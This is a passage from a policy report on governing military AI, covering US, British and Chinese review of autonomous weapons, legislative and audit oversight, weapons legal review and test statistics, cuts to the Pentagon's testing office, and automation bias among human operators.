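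3. Before fielding, three people must approve again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the one for Research and Engineering. At this stage they need results as well as plans. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, somebody must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete.
4. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer covers the weapon, the service goes back to step 2.
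5. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review.

Any one of the three reviewers can block a weapon. But all of them work under the same secretary, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment runs procurement. A waiver removes the senior review but not the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

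The exemptions probably matter more. A Patriot battery guarding an airbase seems to need no senior review even in automatic mode, because a crew supervises it and it fires at objects. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the department intends a weapon to do. Tan, writing for Just Security in July 2026, notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Those weapons would count as autonomous under the Geneva chair's reading, which is based on capability. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the software chain that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system itself.

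Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had waived the review for any that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new edition, the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon.

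The five-step procedure may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. He also ordered a yearly review of the directive. Tan still described the update as pending in July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new rules may be secret.

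Reviewers are also under more pressure to approve. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone systems that he signed in September 2026. Officials who reject a request must attach a signed explanation and send it to a joint task force, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. These rules are reasonable for equipment that shoots at drones, since a delay can get soldiers killed. But for a weapon that attacks people, requiring an explanation only for refusals would push reviewers towards approval.

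Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including the decision-support software that the American directive leaves out. Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest cases go to senior officials or ministers. Ministers must answer questions in Parliament, which gives outsiders a limited chance to scrutinise the ministry's decisions. In 2025 the government reorganised the ministry and put procurement under a National Armaments Director, so any Responsible AI Senior Officer who works for the director has to supervise projects that the director runs.

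### A central executive body coordinates

A central body can settle disputes between ministries and stop a service from taking its request to whichever office is most likely to approve it. China has gone furthest in centralizing supervision. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, while a separate party commission directs civilian digital policy through the Cyberspace Administration of China. Xi Jinping chairs both commissions, so the military and civilian chains of authority both lead to him.

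On the civilian side, the standards committee TC260 published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The framework separates risks in the technology itself, risks in its use, and wider effects on society. The new version adds a method for grading risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It also adds a principle of trustworthy use to prevent loss of control. Its recommendations carry no penalties of their own. They give regulators and companies a shared checklist, much of which an army could use, but TC260 has no authority over the army.

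China's legislators have made the same distinction in binding law. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission. The commission's general regulations on testing military equipment have been in force since February 2022, but it has published only a summary of them.

Almost nothing a supervisor would need to know about the Chinese military's own controls is public. Outsiders don't know who approves an autonomous weapon, whether a military lawyer can block one, whether anyone has ever blocked one, or who can withdraw a system after an accident. Chinese officers discuss the dangers in print. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found experts worried about data, communications and whether commanders could trust the systems. Those articles are evidence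 that people inside the military know about the problems, but they reveal little about its rules. The military may have strict secret controls, but other states have no way to give China credit for them.

The American version is newer and much weaker. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. A few days earlier, Trump had ordered officials to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among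 others. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to deliver a report on risks and opportunities.

The White House has released few details about the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, relying on media accounts of the charter, says that the Force will consider whether the law should make AI companies report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The accounts describe no power to inspect or halt a weapon. Michael is also the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who signs off on a weapon before it enters development, and Hegseth is a member. So the Force can hardly be an outside check on the Pentagon, though it may still be useful for coordination. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,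 objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

### Parliaments, auditors and courts

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, revealed more about the Pentagon's practices than the department had disclosed. In October 2026 the GAO published answers from officials on ten projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

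Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, which is less binding than a directive. Still, it is a bad sign that three officials couldn't say whether monitoring would happen. The auditors could publish these findings and recommend changes, but they could not suspend a project.

A single legislator can do even less. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting Directive 3000.09 in a hurry. He asked six questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and requested answers by 26 June (Gallego 2026). Hegseth had no legal duty to reply. A whole legislature can change the law, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes one attempt. However, a bill approved in committee has no legal force until both chambers pass it and either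 the president signs it or they override his veto.

Courts can issue orders that a ministry must obey. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court told the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because of the clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the decision belonged to the minister, gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence, and left the ban in place in the meantime. Judges can therefore halt a defence activity, but only after somebody with the right to sue has learned enough to bring a case, so a secret targeting program may never come before them.

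### Companies limit themselves under outside audit

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the results and make sure any problems get fixed.

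The Accord itself creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories accept only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A signed public promise might still have some legal effect. If a company advertised an outside audit that never took place, regulators could have a claim for deception under American consumer-protection law. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust problems.

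The arrangement has a more basic limit for military uses. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so if the company has no control on targeting, the auditor has nothing to check there. An auditor without a security clearance also would not see a classified deployment. In the June memorandum, Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Company limits on use can matter, depending on the contract, but outside audit covers the product far better than its military use.

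### Pressure from experts, users and civil society

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Nobody had appointed the employees as supervisors, and they had no legal power over the Pentagon, but they could embarrass Google or quit.

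The victory was real but limited, because other contractors took over the work and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Employees have the most influence when their skills are scarce and their employer has plenty of other business. They have very little at a company that depends on defence contracts.

Outside experts have had a more lasting effect by drafting rules for officials to adopt. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from outside the Pentagon, held public meetings and in 2019 proposed five ethical principles for military AI, under which its use should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board could not enforce the principles, but the secretary of defence adopted them in February 2020, and the 2023 directive repeats all five. Soldiers who use a system every week also know things that no panel does, such as which alerts everyone ignores.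 A supervisor can learn this with little effort by giving soldiers a protected way to report it.

### What civilian AI law leaves out

The big new AI laws do little to cover these gaps. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed of them, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company supplies them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence altogether. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

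Governments have a constitutional reason for this exemption. EU members never gave the Union control of their national security, and few would have accepted an AI law that reopened that question. The exemption also depends more on how a system is used than on what the system is. If a police force uses a military image-recognition system to search for ordinary suspects, the AI Act can apply to that use. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian chatbot to rank targets, though it still covers the same chatbot when sold to a bank. The law of armed conflict still applies to the army, but it gives civilian regulators no right of inspection.

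The United States had a partial substitute in National Security Memorandum 25 and its companion framework, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024. The framework listed forbidden uses of AI by security agencies, such as removing the human from decisions on nuclear weapons. Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the list, and ordered officials to write a new policy within 90 days. He kept commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the Constitution and privacy law. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the assurances about rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

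State AI security institutes don't fill the gap either. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. Both depend largely on companies agreeing to give them access, and neither has a general power to block a release. The British institute works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, so it has some knowledge of military questions, but it needs the ministry's invitation to enter a command centre, read a targeting system's logs or watch operators use the system. A good test result from such an institute is therefore evidence about a model before an army connects it to maps, sensors and weapons, but provides little evidence about the system afterwards.

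### Secret institutions using opaque systems

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, calls the resulting problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy around national security agencies, which keeps out legislators, judges and the public. The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even the officials who use it may not understand. An inspector with clearance can normally ask an official to explain a decision, but an official who relied on a model that nobody can explain may not be able to give a full answer.

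Something like this happened before modern AI. From 2006 a US court allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, provided that it searched them only for numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency's software had been comparing new records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The agency said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The judges had clearances and legal power but no way to look at the software themselves, so for more than two years they relied on incorrect descriptions of it.

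The usual first remedy is to give inspectors security clearances, but the phone-records case suggests that they also need the right to see logs and run their own tests, and enough engineers to interpret the results. Hiring those engineers is expensive because they can earn far more at an AI company. An inspectorate made up mostly of lawyers would rely on the same descriptions that the judges read.

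Statutory reports are less burdensome. In a 2023 Lawfare essay, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks considered borrowing from covert action law, which requires a president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Congress has taken smaller steps. It requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the defence act for 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Because those reports cover only weapons classed as autonomous, they could leave out a capable weapon that the department fields as semi-autonomous.

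Budget control gives legislators a way to enforce the other remedies. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. A legislature could do the same with a targeting program, releasing the second year's money only when inspectors confirm that they have had access. Ministers will look for ways around such conditions. The Pentagon wants Congress to give a planned Autonomous Warfare Command new purchasing powers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November as saying that without new legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Funding conditions should therefore name the activity as well as the office, so that they still apply if a program moves to another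 office.

### Leaks and delay

Military officials object that outsiders leak, and some outsiders do. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after showing a reporter an unpublished draft report, and in 2018 the committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with journalists. But the most damaging American leaks came from insiders such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, the contractor Edward Snowden and the air national guardsman Jack Teixeira.

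That comparison unfairly favors the overseers, since millions of Americans hold clearances and only a small group of legislators and staff handle the committees' secrets. A count of leaks suggests that clearing a few dozen more people would add little to the risk governments already accept by clearing millions, but it can't show that a legislator is more trustworthy than an officer. The agencies have also still been able to run secret operations during half a century of oversight by intelligence committees.

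Delay is the stronger objection, at least for some decisions. A committee can't approve each shot, and hardly anyone suggests it should. Most supervision happens months before a battle, when officials approve a weapon, or afterwards, when investigators read the logs. Intelligence law already has a workable answer for urgent cases. The US attorney general can start emergency surveillance at once but must apply to a court within seven days. In Britain a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant alone, but a judicial commissioner must review it within three working days, and the warrant lapses if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

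The same method would work for an urgent change to a weapon. The commander could use the changed weapon immediately, but permission would end after three days unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. This is much better than a waiver with no end date, but it doesn't help anyone killed in those three days, so states should not use it for a weapon's first attack on people.

The record of intelligence oversight gives more reason to worry that supervisors will be too soft. The American surveillance court has approved the great majority of applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved. The approval rate is high partly because officials drop or correct weak applications beforehand, which is a benefit. But a supervisor who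 hears only from the applicant will miss things, so whoever supervises AI should also hear from somebody whose job is to argue against approval.

### A minimum design

A small state doesn't have the resources for all five models, but it can separate the office that approves systems from the office that buys them. Britain learned to do this after a Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the plane's safety assessment had been badly flawed and that cost-cutting had distracted the Ministry of Defence from safety. The government then set up a separate Military Aviation Authority. The authority is still part of the ministry, so the separation didn't require sharing any more secrets outside it.

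The Pentagon is moving the other way on drones. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a small office that leads planning for the new command and can influence funding, testing priorities and purchases across the services. Its head, Owen West, reports directly to Hegseth. Putting one person in charge may well end a lot of duplication, and West does not sign senior reviews under the 2023 directive. But his office is under orders to field drones quickly, so it is risky to let it help decide which tests matter. The approving office should choose its own tests, have its own budget, and report to someone whose success doesn't depend on delivery dates. It should give signed reasons for both approvals and refusals.

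One body must also have the power to stop a system that is already in use. If several bodies can only express concern, each can assume that another will act. The law should name who holds the power, which could be the approving office or a separate inspector. The power should cover decision-support software as well as weapons, and apply to every copy of a system at once. Armed forces already accept such stops for machines they rely on. After a fatal crash off Japan, the US military grounded its whole fleet of Osprey aircraft from December 2023 to March 2024.

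In wartime, a minister may need to overrule an order to shut down a system, for example when a faulty air-defence system is the only one protecting a city. The minister should have to do so in writing, for a fixed number of days, and send a copy to a security-cleared parliamentary committee at the same time. When those days run out, the system shuts down again until the body that stopped it agrees to a restart or the minister signs a new order.

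## Legal review and testing before use

Before approving a new weapon for use, the responsible office needs lawyers to assess whether using it would break the law and testers to measure how often it does something its makers did not intend. For most weapons, the two groups can work separately. A lawyer can review a rifle without knowing what it will hit, because the soldier decides that. But the ICRC (2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The legal review of such a weapon therefore depends on the test results.

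### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. During the drafting, some states proposed an international body to do this, but the idea won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. Article 36 sets no procedure and does not require a state to publish the result.

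More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia and Britain. The United States, Israel and India have not. Lawyers still debate whether customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, puts the same duty on states that haven't joined. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines that question. The case for a customary duty is weaker if fewer states carry out reviews. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, and an article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, contrasts it with Israel on this point.

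Specialists tend to estimate that around twenty states review weapons systematically, but nobody has a reliable count. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote of "limited state practice" and no standard methods. According to a summary on the blog barnoldlaw (2024), experts from eight states attended a meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons that Australia hosted in April 2024: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Other states may review weapons in secret, but most parties to the protocol have given no sign that they have a procedure.

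It is also unclear whether the duty covers decision-support software. A program that only proposes targets is not obviously a weapon, and states do not review maps or spreadsheets under Article 36. But if a unit routinely attacks whatever a program proposes, the program and the routine together look a lot like a method of warfare. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* discusses Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza and treats it as a broader failure to respect IHL rather than a straightforward breach of the review duty. Even while the legal question is unsettled, a state can adopt a policy of reviewing any software whose output regularly changes who or what its forces attack.

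Even a thorough legal review will miss some dangerous faults. Liivoja (2025) notes in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* that no rule of IHL protects soldiers from their own side's weapons, so a system prone to friendly fire could pass. IHL does not expressly require weapons to be reliable either, although he finds it hard to see how anyone could take proper precautions with an unreliable one. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) call such reviews "essential but insufficient" in the subtitle of *Legal Reviews of Military AI*.

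### A review from start to finish

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for enemy howitzers and attacks them without human approval. The review starts with the intended use. "Attacks two named types of tracked howitzer, in open farmland, by day" is a better description than "finds artillery", which is too vague to test. Britain's JSP 936 also requires project teams to identify everyone the system might affect, including the targets. For this drone, the list should include farmers, because a combine harvester may look like a tracked howitzer in a heat sensor's image.

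The next step is to state the drone's limits, such as the largest search area, the longest flight and the worst visibility allowed, and what it does when it loses its satellite signal. For each limit, the reviewer should know whether the software enforces it or a commander has to remember it.

The next step is testing in realistic conditions. Armed forces often rate new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, where level 7 means a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Tests therefore need to include fog, wrecks, decoys and many harvesters, as well as people trying to fool the system. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent days training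 a detector to spot US Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

Testers should record every failure they find in words a commander can use. For example, if a drone confuses harvesters with howitzers beyond two kilometres, testers should state that distance so that officers know when not to use the drone. An empty record usually means that the testing was not thorough.

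Approval should come with conditions based on that record. The army might allow the drone only by day, outside the harvest season and for a year. In the United States, some weapons also need senior approval under Directive 3000.09. The drone should go through another review after any later change that affects targeting, including a new target type, a new sensor, a retrained model or a move to different terrain.

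### How many tests are enough

Say the drone attacks the wrong thing in a fraction *p* of its missions. If the missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% needs enough trials that a drone with a 1% rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

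The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

These numbers assume no failures. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Officials may therefore be strongly tempted to blame a failure on the test range and leave it out of the count.

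The tester must also decide what counts as a trial. A 1% error rate per mission may be tolerable for some uses, but a 1% error rate per vehicle is much worse, because a drone that flies past 500 civilian vehicles would misidentify about five of them. The trials must be independent too. Running the same image through the same software 299 times usually gives the same answer each time, so those runs amount to one trial.

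The result applies only to the conditions tested. If all 299 flights took place over dry fields, the drone could have a perfect record and still fail every time it flies in snow. If it did, and a tenth of its wartime missions were in snow, its real failure rate would be at least 10%. To support the 1% claim separately for each of the 20 combinations of five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, the tester would need 5,980 trials without a failure.

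Simulation makes it practical to run that many tests, and Browne and Bailey expect that some systems will need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. But simulated snow is only as accurate as its programmers' understanding of snow, so some real flights are needed to check the simulator. Testing also can't cover a new decoy that an enemy invents after the tests end.

### When the software keeps changing

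A review approves only one version of a system. The US Army developed the M16 rifle with one cartridge propellant and switched to another in the 1960s. Rifles then jammed in combat in Vietnam, and a 1967 congressional inquiry put much of the blame on the switch.

Software changes far more often than ammunition. Retraining the howitzer drone on pictures of snow alters the same model that recognises howitzers in summer, so improving it for one season can cause errors in another, and the old test results are no longer strong evidence. If the developer sends an update every two weeks, repeating the 299 trials for each one requires 7,774 trials a year. But skipping updates is also dangerous, because the enemy keeps adapting. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes this conflict between changing a weapon quickly to counter deception and reviewing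 every change. States have faced a similar problem with cyber weapons, which also change constantly, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on that experience for guidance on AI.

One workable compromise is for lawyers to approve a range of changes in advance, such as better recognition of the same two howitzers in the same terrain. The testing office then tests each new version on a set of cases the developer has never seen, which may take only hours. If a version does worse in any category or the change goes beyond the approved range, the full review starts again. The office has to refresh its cases regularly, because developers who keep getting scores back will learn how to raise them.

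A system that learns during a mission is harder to review and test, because by the end of the flight it is no longer the version that was tested. For weapons, it seems safer to freeze the model before take-off, collect data in flight and retrain at base.

### Whether American purchasing rules require these steps

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's rules would require a program to do this kind of work. It covers the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software, and related guidance on testing, security and AI.

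They invented a program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and took it through the planning documents that the pathway requires. They did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the rules worked for the flight planner but not for the targeting program, the problem probably lay in how the rules handle AI. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance "Explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "Partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" if it offered nothing useful.

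| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Where training data came from and how accurate its labels must be |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided the program office finds the separate guidance on testing AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | Which changes or declines in performance require retraining or new approval |
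| Human oversight | Partial | Any required plan or review gate |

The existing rules were generally enough for the flight planner. The Pentagon also has many principles about human oversight that apply to the targeting program, but the pathway requires no oversight plan, and no review gate (a point where a program needs approval to continue) checks for one. A team could therefore finish planning without anyone confirming that the operator will be able to override the system. Lugo and Davis also warn that teams may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update, in which case the system would not get a second review.

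One person did all the rating, the program was fictional, and the analysis stopped at the planning phase, so the study can't show what program offices do in practice. A careful office could write its own oversight plan. But the main finding depends less on the rater's judgment than the other ratings do, since anyone can check whether the pathway's instructions require such a plan.

### The Pentagon's testing office since the cuts

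Rules on testing also need people to apply them. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to assess independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in May 2025. He said that they would save $300 million a year and that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they feared the loss of an independent check.

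The GAO reported in June 2026 that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Some have since been restored. The team figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January 2026, but they may leave some out, because the figures for before the cuts add up to only 89. The cyber team has nearly recovered, with nine posts compared with ten before the cuts, while the land weapons team has five compared with 19.

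The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programs were canceled or merged, but in other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Staff told GAO auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. The GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

Fast-track programs are the bigger worry for AI, since commanders want new drones and software quickly. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. In a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), critics in Congress quote the GAO's concern that the services may be using the fast track to avoid testing requirements.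 They also say the cuts ended the office's contract with the institute that ran a central store of test data, leaving staff without access to it for about two months.

In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director said that the office had continued to provide independent evaluations. But outsiders can no longer check this easily. On 30 July 2026 the new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is plausible for future reports, but it is a poor reason to withdraw old ones, which any interested government has had years to copy. At the end of August, readers still needed a military access card to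 see the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### The case for fielding first and correcting later

Hegseth's complaint about speed has some merit. Soldiers who face drone attacks every night would reasonably prefer a jammer that works 70% of the time now to one that works 95% of the time next year. Combat also provides evidence that a test range can't, because the enemy is real. And delay does not always improve safety. An earlier GAO report, cited in the critics' letter, found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely do not reflect the practice of involving testers early. Problems found late are slow and expensive to fix, so testing sooner may be part of the remedy for delay.

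Fielding a system early is easiest to defend when a failure mostly harms the people who chose to use it. This is usually true of the jammer. It is not true of software that proposes people in a city as targets, because the civilians it might get killed had no say in its use, and a later update won't help them. For a weapon between these extremes, such as the howitzer drone, an army could start with a few copies in an area without civilians and have a person confirm each target from a separate source. It would also need a way to withdraw every copy at once, a date on which permission ends, and someone to collect reports of failures, since otherwise they are unlikely to be corrected later.

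The legal review still has to come first, since Article 36 has no exception for urgency. The review can be quick if the intended use is narrow, and an army can widen the use as evidence comes in.

### Signs of a hollow review

A legislator or auditor who can't see secret test results can still ask for simple counts, such as how many systems the reviewers have refused. As with the American surveillance court's high approval rate, a count of zero doesn't prove that the review is a formality, but the review office should be able to name designs that changed because of its objections. If it has never refused or changed a system, it is probably just recording decisions that others have made.

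Another sign of how well reviews work is how many approvals carry conditions. Every AI system performs badly in some circumstances, so an unconditional approval suggests that the testers did not find those circumstances or that nobody told the commander about them.

The number of reviews should also depend partly on how many software versions have been fielded. If the howitzer drone is on its thirtieth version and the file contains one review, the auditor should ask who decided that none of the other 29 versions affected targeting, and on what evidence.

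## Making human control work in practice

Officials often approve a targeting system on condition that a person confirms each target. The condition achieves little if that person approves whatever appears on the screen, and several ordinary pressures encourage this. The operator may have only seconds for each decision, with hundreds more targets waiting, and the display may show the machine's conclusion without the evidence behind it. Operators who have relied on software for years may no longer be able to do the task unaided. Refusing a target may also mean arguing with a superior who wants the strike.

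Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing it against other evidence, leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss dangers the machine did not flag. People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because a machine gave it. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced its answer with their own wrong one. Teaching operators only to distrust machines would therefore also get people killed.

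### What the Patriot crews knew

In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on its way back from Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Less than two weeks later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that routinely relied on the automated settings.

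British investigators reported in 2004 that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no direct link to their headquarters. Their training focused on generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms. The investigators also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the causes were not all on the ground.

The crew could have held their fire, but most of what they knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it, and they had no time to get a second opinion. The investigators believed the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, but waiting would have been hard for people who thought a missile was heading for their radar.

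### How often people follow bad advice

Experiments can measure this kind of deference, although they do not reproduce the fear. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

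Among people who received AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. The pattern is suggestive, but many participants had good reason to take advice, because in the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing. The full statistical model, which also included age and education, explained very little of the variation between people.

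Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Their participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

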